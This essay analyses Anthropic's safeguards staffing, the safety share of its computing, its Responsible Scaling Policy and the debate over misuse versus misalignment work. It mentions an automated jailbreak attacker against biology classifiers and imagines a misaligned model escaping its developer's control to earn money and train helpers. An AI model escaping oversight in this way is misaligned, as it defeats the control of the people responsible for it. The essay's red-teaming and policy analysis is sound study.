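In June 2026, Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus, in which a company planning to sell shares to the public must describe its finances and the risks of investing in it. The Indian Express, drawing on Reuters' later review of the draft, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed how much it had spent on safety research. Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

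The company itself confirms that skilled researchers are scarce. It describes competition for them between making models safer and making them more capable. Safeguards and oversight might also compete with each other, but only for people who could do either job, and an expert in explosives probably couldn't do oversight research.

The draft that Reuters reviewed had no safety figure, but the document kept changing, so later versions may contain one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in the version filed publicly on 26 October, left the share price blank and stated on its cover that the information was incomplete. The version that Mint reviewed assumed a price of $74.

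The other accounts in the draft give little indication of how much Anthropic spent on safeguards staff. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went on computing and infrastructure. The remaining $5.32 billion covered everything else, including salaries for safeguards staff and every other department.

A published total for safety research might not help much in measuring safeguards work either. Running a classifier on customers' conversations is part of the cost of providing the product, so a company could reasonably count the engineers who maintain it as product staff. Its safeguards spending could then double without changing the safety research total.

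### The safety share of computing power

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 6% of the computing power used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, and that the share was about 12% for research carried out by AI. Mint dates the week to 13–20 July.

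The 12% is safety's share of computing in the AI-driven part of the research, and the 6% is its share across all the research, so the two figures are not the ends of a range. If the AI-driven part used a fraction *f* of all the research computing, its safety work used 0.12 × *f* of the total. That can't exceed 0.06, so *f* was at most about one half. If *f* was a quarter, safety took 4% of the computing in the remaining research. We therefore can't infer much about the company's overall priorities from the 12% without knowing *f*.

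The reports don't make clear what Anthropic counted as safety in the 6% figure. Soni and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* both refer to "safety work". Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that the share went to safety monitoring. If Ghaffary's description is exact, the figure would mostly cover systems that watch models and users, and leave out much oversight research. If the broader description is right, it could include oversight research, classifier training and tests for dangerous capabilities. None of these reports divides the 6% between safeguards and oversight, so the figure can't show which Anthropic favoured.

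The figure probably understates safety work somewhat. Anthropic called its estimates conservative because it counted computing that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people. The same is true of much safeguards work. Generating millions of training examples for a classifier takes a lot of computing, but deciding whether to ban a customer takes hardly any, so Anthropic could hire a hundred analysts to make those decisions without noticeably changing the share of its computing that counts as safety work.

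The 6% figure is a share of research and development, so it may exclude the classifiers that run on customers' conversations. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing and publish how they divide it. Its sample log lists a misuse classifier, run by a user called "safeguards", under monitoring, which is a separate category from research and development. If Anthropic keeps its accounts in a similar way, the 6% excludes the classifiers that check every conversation with its most capable models. That would leave out fairly little computing, since Anthropic put the extra computing for its 2026 classifier design at about 1%, but a much larger share of staff, because keeping those classifiers working takes many people.

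As a rough guide to the money involved, 6% of Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure in 2025 would be about $440 million. A 6% safety share of research computing alone would have cost less, because part of that total went on serving customers. The 6% figure also comes from one week in 2026, and the share may have been quite different in 2025.

One week can't show a trend, and this one may not have been typical. Staff were refining the biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5 at the time. If Anthropic counted that work as safety research, the share may have been higher than usual.

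Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly and to let independent evaluators monitor them from inside the company. It expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together. Repeated figures would show whether safety's share was rising, but outsiders would need a further breakdown to learn whether safeguards or oversight accounted for any rise. The log that Dean and Larsen propose records who ran each job and for what purpose, so a company that kept one could work out how much went to each. But their proposal is mainly about separating research that makes models more capable from everything else, and a company could publish those two totals without revealing how it divided its safety work.

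## Why companies expanded these teams

Anthropic hired safeguards staff as its models approached the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but any of several other changes in the same years could have led it to hire them. Its revenue multiplied, spies and resellers began using its products, and governments started to regulate frontier models.

The cause of the hiring has implications for oversight research. If the policy drove it, the people who chose the policy's thresholds also decided, perhaps unintentionally, where many safety staff worked. If Anthropic would have hired the same people anyway, changing the policy would have freed few of them for other work.

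### The threshold as a forcing function

Holden Karnofsky has made the most detailed case for the policy's influence. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it. He joined full-time in January 2025 and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties could bias his assessment, but his work at Anthropic also let him see how its departments responded to the policy.

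Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks in the few fields its strongest classifiers cover. He calls the policy a forcing function, a public target that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off.

Running classifiers depends on many departments, each with other priorities. Protection is weak if only some of them treat the work as urgent, because a good classifier is useless on a partner's platform where nobody has installed it. Anthropic's leaders published the goal, which showed everyone in the company that they backed it. An engineer who needed another team's time could then point to the goal instead of persuading that team from scratch that jailbreaks were dangerous.

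The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people across the company and heard about decisions that might endanger the goal. Missing the goal would have embarrassed the company and annoyed its leaders, and Karnofsky thinks researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because of this pressure. The pressure continued after the launch. When staff considered granting an exemption or changing a classifier, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the public safeguards report.

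A commitment doesn't have to be unbreakable to lead a company to expand these teams. Karnofsky never expected these policies to make companies pause on their own, and he thought much of the policies' effect would come from the fear of embarrassment.

Karnofsky doesn't claim that every threshold had this effect. The ASL-3 security standard did lead Anthropic to add security staff and concentrate on a few measures, particularly limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which slow down any attempt to copy out a model's weights. But staff disagreed about whether the standard covered threats from sophisticated employees, and Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights took attention away from many small, dull improvements.

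The next level, ASL-4, seems to have created little urgency. People at Anthropic generally understood it to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Leaders thought models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development or slowing it almost to a halt. He concluded that commitments work best as forcing functions when the target is ambitious but achievable.

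The contrast between ASL-3 and ASL-4 is some of the better evidence for his account, because Anthropic and its leaders were much the same in both cases. However, he decided which targets were achievable after seeing which ones Anthropic had met, so hindsight may have influenced his judgment. He is also unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it got, but the policy could have caused that effort either way.

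### Pressures that needed no threshold

A company with no threshold policy would still have needed more safeguards staff as it grew. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the number of customers bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. If one in ten of them asked for an exemption from a classifier (an invented rate), the number of requests for staff to vet would have risen from about 95 to about 1,190, even with the same rules and models.

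Anthropic also had many customers who broke its rules, and it estimated that they brought in 5–7% of its 2026 revenue. That estimate covers much more than dangerous misuse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) describes the violations as breaches of usage policies or commercial terms. *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) ("Anthropic may have earned up to $2.3 billion from violators of Claude's access rules"), in the Russian trade publication Sostav, gives unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries, including Russia, as examples.

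Anthropic therefore had plenty of enforcement work unrelated to weapons. Sostav reports that Anthropic tightened its checks on users in August and September 2026, and that many owners of Russian accounts were blocked in October. But the company also had financial reasons to go slowly. It collects payments from violators until it catches them, and it warned investors that stricter enforcement could hold back growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). It has a clearer incentive to act against rival developers who train their models on Claude's answers, since they may use those answers to compete with it.

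More serious attacks also created work for these teams. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had already seen coordinated, sophisticated attempts to use its systems for espionage. Stopping such attempts can require looking for patterns across many accounts, because any single request may look innocent. A company would want people who can do that even without a policy on biological weapons.

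Business customers such as banks don't want the services they build on Claude to help fraudsters, but they also want their own data kept private. Anthropic lets many customers choose "zero data retention", which means it doesn't store their conversations. This makes misuse much harder to find after the fact. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi mentioned the data-retention problems of Claude Fable 5 while explaining why Anthropic had struggled against its rivals that summer. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported that Anthropic introduced a system in September that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Engineers had to build this more complicated system because customers objected to the simple version of monitoring.

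The risk of lawsuits is another reason to expand these teams. Anthropic warned investors that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, and pointed to its guardrails and its access programmes for trusted users, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If a terrorist used Claude to make a weapon, victims would ask what the company had done to prevent it. Shareholders could also sue if Anthropic let the guardrails it had described to investors lapse.

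Finally, companies came under new legal requirements. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and require developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Neither law requires a particular classifier, but a company that has described its classifiers in such a framework can't quietly stop using them.

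Companies' early voluntary threshold policies may have helped produce the laws that now push them to keep those policies. Karnofsky argues that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do, and that much of the most promising regulation consists of a requirement to have something like an RSP.

### Which came first

If growth or regulation caused the hiring, we would expect the cause to have come first. The revenue figures here are from Financial Express.

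| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Safeguards | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | First RSP in September | None specific to frontier models in the EU or California |
| 2024 | $386 million | ASL-3 protections under construction by October | EU adopts its AI Act |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | ASL-3 active from May; public recruitment later in the year | EU duties for general-purpose models apply from August |
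| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | RSP 3.0 in February; broad biology blocking for Fable 5 in June | SB 53 in force from January |

In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that its teams were already developing the classifiers and monitoring for ASL-3, about seven months before it activated them. Its business was much smaller then, and it took in over 40 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2024. The European duties and the Californian law did not yet apply. The original classifier project therefore fits the forcing-function account much better than an account based on customers or law.

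The timing of the Claude Opus 4 launch also suggests that Anthropic was acting to meet its own policy, which would have required it to withhold the model without ASL-3 or a stopgap. If Anthropic had been responding to rising abuse, it would have had no particular reason to finish the safeguards by release day.

Companies can prepare for laws before they take effect, though. California's legislature passed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and although the governor vetoed it the next month, Anthropic's managers knew that some regulation was likely. But it's hard to see why expected regulation would have led them to build a biology classifier in particular and have it ready by May 2025.

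The models were also becoming more dangerous, which makes the policy's effect harder to isolate. People who feared that Claude would soon help someone make a weapon might have built the classifiers when they did even without a policy. Anthropic's leaders wrote the RSP because they had this fear, so it may partly record what they already intended to do. Karnofsky's description of busy departments with different priorities offers a reply, since leaders may sincerely want something and still fail to get it from the rest of the company. But this reply rests on his judgement of what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe.

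Timing is much less useful for explaining the growth after May 2025. The head of Safeguards was recruiting after the ASL-3 protections were already in place, and the openings for weapons and fraud analysts came later, in 2026. By then the company had to maintain what it had built, serve far more customers and prepare for more capable models, so we would expect more hiring under any of the explanations.

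### Biology, cyberattacks and fraud

If companies expanded these teams because of capability thresholds, their strongest protections should be in the fields that have thresholds. Companies responding to ordinary abuse would instead start with the most common kinds of abuse.

OpenAI started with content that upset users and embarrassed customers, which companies had reason to deal with even without a capability threshold. In 2022, before any company had a threshold policy, OpenAI offered developers a free classifier that covered hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, but not biological weapons.

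At launch, Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons, a subject that very few people ask about with bad intent. They cost money to run and blocked some paying biologists. Staff also concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which the policy singled out. In the notes to version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic said its main concern was large numbers of people gaining access to an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. A team worried mainly about everyday abuse would be unlikely to build such a narrow system.

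Self-interest might lead a cautious company to put its strongest filter on the rarest danger. One mass-casualty attack traced to Claude could ruin Anthropic, while ordinary fraud probably wouldn't. This could explain why Anthropic chose biology, but it doesn't so easily explain why the team followed the policy's particular specifications.

The classifiers that came later fit the threshold explanation less well. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was also checking requests to its newest Opus models for cyberattacks and distillation. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic listed four thresholds:

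- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- help with new and far deadlier ones;
- models in a position to commit serious sabotage;
- models that can automate research in fields such as AI itself.

None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers customers using Claude to break into computers, and the changes Anthropic announced up to version 3.4 did not add one. The policy has no threshold for distillation either, which Anthropic has an obvious commercial motive to prevent. So Anthropic built classifiers in at least two fields where its policy had no threshold for customers' misuse. OpenAI's framework does include cyberattack as a tracked category, so its cyber protections could be a response to a threshold.

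Anthropic probably developed strong classifiers for biology because of the threshold, then used the same methods elsewhere because of ordinary business and security pressures. Once a team has a pipeline for writing rules, generating examples and retraining a classifier, adding another field takes much less work than starting from nothing. Anthropic would have needed the fraud analysts and the staff who catch resellers even if it had built none of these classifiers.

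### Companies with looser commitments

In principle, we could compare companies that have strict thresholds with companies that have vague ones or none. If both groups had built equally strong protections, the thresholds would look unimportant.

Among the large developers, Google DeepMind is the closest to a test of whether companies need detailed criteria to build safeguards, because it specifies less in advance than Anthropic. Its probes against cyberattacks suggest that a company can build sophisticated classifiers without such criteria. But Google DeepMind does have cyber thresholds, so its example doesn't show what a company would do without any.

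Every large developer faced growing use, and many faced the same laws, yet FAR.AI found large differences between their protections. These outside pressures evidently weren't enough to produce uniformly strong protection. But the differences don't prove that stricter commitments caused the better protections. A company whose leaders worry a lot about misuse is likely to write a stricter policy and also to build better filters, even if the policy itself has no effect. FAR.AI's comparison also measured how well protections worked, not how many people worked on them.

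METR lists twelve developers with safety policies, which leaves few frontier companies without one to compare them with. Those companies may also differ in their customers, their finances and the laws they face.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026. This lets us compare the same company before and after the change, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies.

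In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, it argued that this could backfire because, if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to on its own.

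In its own plan, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. These included classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, vetting of customers who receive exemptions, red-teaming, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. But Anthropic no longer promised to hold a model back if the protections fell short.

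Anthropic kept a promise to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year:

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
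- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded that almost no meaningful commitments on model releases remained.

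Anthropic kept much of what Karnofsky had described, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to ensure that the policy had enough resources. Anthropic also now had to publish its safety goals in the Roadmap and report on risk every three to six months, including any noteworthy change in its protections and any goal it had missed. It described the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and said it would grade itself on them openly. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025. He thought the old policy had worked mostly because everyone knew that leaders backed a goal, and little because of the threat of having to stop.

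### Safeguards work after the loosening

Anthropic kept working on safeguards when it dropped the promise to hold models back. In February 2026, for example, it set a red-teaming goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). The method had to be at least as effective as the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed by the target date of 1 January 2027.

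Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Staff built an automated attacker and ran it against three generations of the biology classifiers that the company had used in its products, using the same eight questions that outside attackers had worked on between April and September. Across the 24 pairs of question and classifier, the automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human attackers had taken weeks or months.

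This is substantial safeguards research, done after the loosening. However, Anthropic judged its own success and had not yet published the detailed account it planned. The result measures skill at attack and doesn't show that the classifiers became harder to break, although a team that can find weaknesses in two days has a much better chance of fixing them before an outsider finds them.

Anthropic's work on another goal suggests that public targets weren't always necessary. The company had promised an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, and staff finished it on 29 March 2026, three days before the deadline. In May Anthropic decided not to set a further public goal because, it wrote, "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". It went ahead with a major project on data retention anyway. The monitoring system it offered to business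 customers in September may have come from that project, though the public accounts don't establish a connection. But the internal processes may themselves have resulted from the years under the old RSP.

Anthropic also set a goal to automate investigations of attacks by January 2027, starting with suspected cyberattacks on some of its products. The automated investigator would need little or no human help. As with the automated red-teaming, success would increase protection without necessarily requiring more staff, and could even reduce the number needed. Continued safeguards work after February therefore does not prove that the team kept growing.

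Anthropic changed other goals. In May, it moved the first deadline for an experimental security project from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on more basic security improvements. In October, it retired a goal on alignment, which included checking a sample of Claude's training data against the principles it publishes for Claude's behaviour. That check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and the company no longer ran it routinely. The company had also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It kept the promise to update the published principles and said it was reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective.

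The red-teaming goal was easier to score than the alignment goal because staff could test whether an automated system outperformed the bounty hunters. If public goals do push companies to act, they will tend to favour work that staff can measure, and misuse classifiers are much easier to measure than most oversight research.

### Why the loosening can't isolate the cause

Safeguards work at Anthropic apparently did not slacken after the company removed the threat that it would have to withdraw a model. This is some evidence against the crudest version of the forcing-function account, in which fear of withdrawal was the main reason for the work before 2026. Karnofsky never relied on that version. He thought publicity, leadership and embarrassment mattered most, and Anthropic kept all three, so he would have expected the work to continue. So would someone who attributes it to pressure from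 customers, attackers and lawyers.

In version 3.0, Anthropic listed the red-teaming goal among the preparations for models that can automate research. Staff working on that goal were therefore also preparing for a capability threshold, and they had a published deadline.

The other pressures increased at about the same time. SB 53 took effect less than two months before version 3.0, in which Anthropic noted that it would address the law's requirements in separate documents. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. In June it filed confidentially to sell shares, so it had new reasons to avoid a public failure of its safeguards. It also released Fable 5, whose abilities in biology led it to block far more than before. If the loss of the old promise did weaken safeguards work, any of these changes could have made up for it.

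Eight months is also not very long. Anthropic already had the classifiers, the staff and the habit of maintaining them, so outsiders would have seen a decline that soon only if managers had decided to dismantle a working system. A gradual loss of priority might take years to become visible. Anthropic could also have kept its biology protections strong while being slower to build protections for the next dangerous field, and we could only discover that once a model became dangerous there.

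If Anthropic had published how many people worked on biology, cyberattacks, fraud and distillation at several dates, outsiders could check whether the fields with thresholds gained staff sooner as models improved. Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July. If staffing for either field changed soon afterwards, with no similar change elsewhere, that would be better evidence that the policy influenced staffing than anything now public.

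## Whether misuse safeguards deserved so much safety staff time

Even if a threshold commitment led Anthropic to build its classifiers, building them may have been a good use of staff time. People in this dispute disagree about whether someone who could work on either misuse or misalignment should choose misuse. Few of them think a company should ignore misuse.

Much of the argument took place in replies to the 2025 recruitment post by Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of Safeguards, so it is mostly about Anthropic. The points about open models, however, apply to any company that sells access to a model.

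### The case against

One person who replied to *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* argued that preventing misuse through Anthropic's own service would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe much less than work on misalignment would. The commenter gave four reasons:

- misuse is a smaller danger than misalignment;
- misuse through a company's service is closer to being solved, or at least to having a cheap solution;
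- people can avoid the service altogether by running a stolen model or an open-weights one, whose weights anyone may download;
- most of the risk from misuse through services comes from other companies' models, which Anthropic's safeguards don't protect.

The commenter thought most people who could do the advertised jobs could do something better, because work on misalignment at Anthropic might improve safety at several companies.

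The effects of these reasons multiply. Suppose half the risk from misuse comes through companies' services, and Anthropic's models account for a quarter of that half (both invented figures). A perfect safeguards team at Anthropic could then remove at most an eighth of the risk from misuse. If misalignment is four times as dangerous as misuse, an alignment team could match that by reducing the risk from misalignment by about 3%.

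But a 3% reduction may be hard to achieve. Nobody knows how much a given amount of oversight research reduces the risk, while safeguards staff can measure how many attacks they block. If misuse is easier to solve, as the commenter says, each hour spent on it achieves more. That is a reason to work on it unless someone else would solve it anyway. Someone else probably would do much of the work, because a serious attack traced to a company's model could ruin the company, and even managers who don't care about humanity would want to avoid that.

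There are also reasons to think misuse is the smaller danger. Large-scale cybercrime or propaganda probably takes an enormous number of requests to a model, so people would notice it well before it had done damage comparable to millions of deaths. Restricting access to powerful models would then be politically feasible. A biological attack might come without that warning, but the attacker would still have to get experiments to work in a laboratory, and few people who can do that want to kill millions.

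A misaligned model wouldn't need a human who wanted to cause a catastrophe. If it escaped its developer's control, it could spend months earning money and training helpers, and the developer couldn't stop it by closing an account. However, many of the obstacles that make catastrophes hard for terrorists would also hinder the model. The critics' case against spending so much staff time on misuse depends on future models being persistent and capable enough to overcome those obstacles, whereas safeguards teams in 2025 were dealing with models that customers were already using.

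Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has criticised Anthropic's priorities for a different reason. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that since its first safety policy the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, including ordinary chatbot errors. People have already used Claude in fraud schemes and attempts to create malware, and cybersecurity researchers reported that someone used it to steal Mexican government data. A manager who accepted her criticism would move staff from weapons classifiers to work on fraud, hacking and reliability, and oversight research might gain no staff.

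### Open and stolen models

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and can often train away its refusals. If an open model helps a weapons-maker as much as Claude does, blocking them on Claude achieves little.

The commenter estimated in 2025 that open models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. By that estimate, open models as capable as Claude Opus 4 would have appeared between November 2025 and May 2026. After that, the classifiers on Opus 4 would have hindered only people who couldn't or didn't want to run an open model.

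The safeguards therefore mostly delay misuse. Anthropic's newest model can do things that open models can't yet, and the classifiers restrict access to those abilities for perhaps a year. That year is valuable if other people use it, for example if vaccine developers prepare for new diseases or firms that make DNA to order check their customers more carefully. If they don't, an attack may just happen later. A safeguards team has little influence over whether other people use the time.

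Open models are a problem for misalignment work too. Anthropic can publish a method for overseeing models but can't make a careless developer use it. The commenter claimed only that alignment research might spread to several companies, which is easier to defend than a claim that it would reach everyone.

Orr's comments on a possible pause by the leading companies also bear on how long the delay lasts. He thinks companies that release open models keep up largely by distilling frontier models. He thought a pause would slow other developers in the short term, because a developer that depends on copying a model can't overtake it by copying it. But he also thought a pause might force those developers to solve the hard problems themselves, which could make them stronger rivals.

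If Orr is right, Anthropic's distillation classifiers may also delay dangerous open models, though no public evidence shows how much they have slowed anyone. Still, the open-weights objection is weaker against a team that works on distillation than against one that only blocks questions about pathogens.

The commenter's expectation that powerful models would be stolen by default is harder to answer. Anthropic had justified a policy change partly by arguing that model theft contributes little to the risk of amateurs making weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*. He argued that as models become more valuable, people may steal them for reasons unrelated to weapons. The weights could then spread widely, and amateurs could get them without stealing anything. Greenblatt thought this might greatly increase the risk, especially as people get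 better at drawing out what a model can do.

Greenblatt's argument is a stronger case for security staff than for oversight researchers. A company that expects thieves to steal its models should be reluctant to assign another ten people to classifiers, but it might do better to have those people protect the weights than study misalignment.

### Karnofsky's criticism from inside Anthropic

Karnofsky credits the Responsible Scaling Policy with making Claude harder to jailbreak, but he has also criticised such policies because a badly chosen requirement can divert safety staff from what should be their top priorities. People who care about safety often do much of the work that the policies create.

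He wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible for the trouble they cause a business. He doesn't value a company's commercial goals for their own sake, but thinks burdensome rules with modest benefits damage safety work. Employees who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but neglect its purpose, and people across the company may come to resent safety work generally.

One of his doubts about the jailbreak work is whether Anthropic was right to make Claude highly resistant in a few fields rather than moderately resistant in many. He also thinks that novices making chemical and biological weapons would not fall in the highest category of possible harm. But he believes the work gave the company practical abilities that it could use later against more serious kinds of misuse.

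Karnofsky's worry that the ASL-3 security standard drew staff away from smaller, broader improvements is partly self-criticism, because he had himself emphasised protecting model weights before he understood how hard they are to protect from the strongest attackers. He still considers protecting them extremely important, and he thinks the limits on data leaving Anthropic's systems were a reasonable bet.

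The ASL-4 protections required at the higher thresholds seemed so far out of reach that Anthropic could either attempt projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't arrive soon. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, the policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky thought this could do the company extreme damage with little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were less capable, or the protections closer to ready, than they might be.

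He doesn't believe Anthropic's judgements were unreasonable. But this kind of pressure could affect staffing as well as safety, since managers use the same assessments to decide which dangers to assign staff to.

Karnofsky led the rewrite, so he had a reason to emphasise the drawbacks of the old requirements, but he was also criticising an approach he had helped to design. He gives good reason to think that thresholds can lead people to do the wrong work. But the alternatives he mentions are mostly broader security and protection against a wider range of misuse, so he doesn't show that those people should have been researching misalignment instead.

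### The case for

In his reply, the head of Safeguards fully endorsed alignment work. His recruitment post had presented misuse as a present and near-term danger. By then, customers were using Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic could not rule out that the model could help someone make a weapon. Selling it without a filter for a month might have led to someone being hurt, while postponing an oversight experiment for a month probably would not have.

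A critic could answer that Anthropic created the urgency by choosing to sell the model, and that the same people could have continued their research if the company had waited. This is a fair criticism of the company, but it doesn't much help someone deciding whether to work there. A single applicant can't stop the release, so the practical question is how much safer their help would make the released model.

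The post also contradicts the idea that misuse was close to being solved. It describes the boundary between useful and dangerous content as "thin and complicated". The post was meant to attract people who like difficult problems, which was a reason to stress the difficulty. But Anthropic later struggled to avoid wrongly blocking biologists and security testers, which suggests that the description wasn't much of an exaggeration.

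His direct answer to the claim that one company's safeguards don't help others was that companies can push each other to improve, which he called "race-to-the-top dynamics". He said that Anthropic's actions had meaningfully influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. Another commenter suggested that safeguards could spread if Anthropic kept publishing its research, and he replied that it planned to. Anthropic published the improved classifier design in 2026.

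His testimony is useful because he had worked on similar problems at the company he says was influenced. But it comes from one person who had just moved to Anthropic, and he didn't say what he had done differently as a result. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use designs that resemble Anthropic's, but they might have arrived at them independently, since any company that has to check millions of conversations cheaply has a reason to put a fast filter in front of a slower one. FAR.AI also found that protections vary greatly between companies, which suggests good practice has spread unevenly.

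Even partial copying by other companies would change the earlier calculation. If Anthropic's work came to cover half of the misuse risk that runs through services, instead of a quarter, the most a perfect team could remove would rise from an eighth of all misuse risk to a quarter.

Another defence is that if AI safety grows from a small field to one with thousands of workers, a handful of research topics may not be able to absorb them all, and some people will be better suited to defending against attacks. This doesn't imply that misuse should get the largest share. At least one defender of research on resistance to attacks would limit it to 5% or 10% of what safety-focused researchers produce. Some supporters of the safeguards team make a separate argument, that its main value lies in methods that carry over to misaligned models.

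### A laboratory trial with novices

These arguments depend on how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Models can score very well on written biology questions, but a person who has never worked in a laboratory may be unable to use their advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

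Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Participants were told what to achieve but not how, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The first of the five tasks was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. Three others formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a kind commonly used to carry genes into cells, and the tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

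The trial comes unusually close to testing the decision Anthropic made in May. The available models included Claude Opus 4, and the researchers had access to versions without safety classifiers. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them from biological sciences, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so they were similar to the people Anthropic's biological threshold describes.

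Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made people worse at the tasks, but it doesn't rule out substantial help either. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

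The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps monitored.

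After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less confidence than their original comparison.

Records of participants' activity suggest why the help was limited. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells.

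A real attacker would have to do much more than the trial's participants did. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks and didn't require participants to combine them into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, practise using the models and have better software. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

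### What a modest effect would mean

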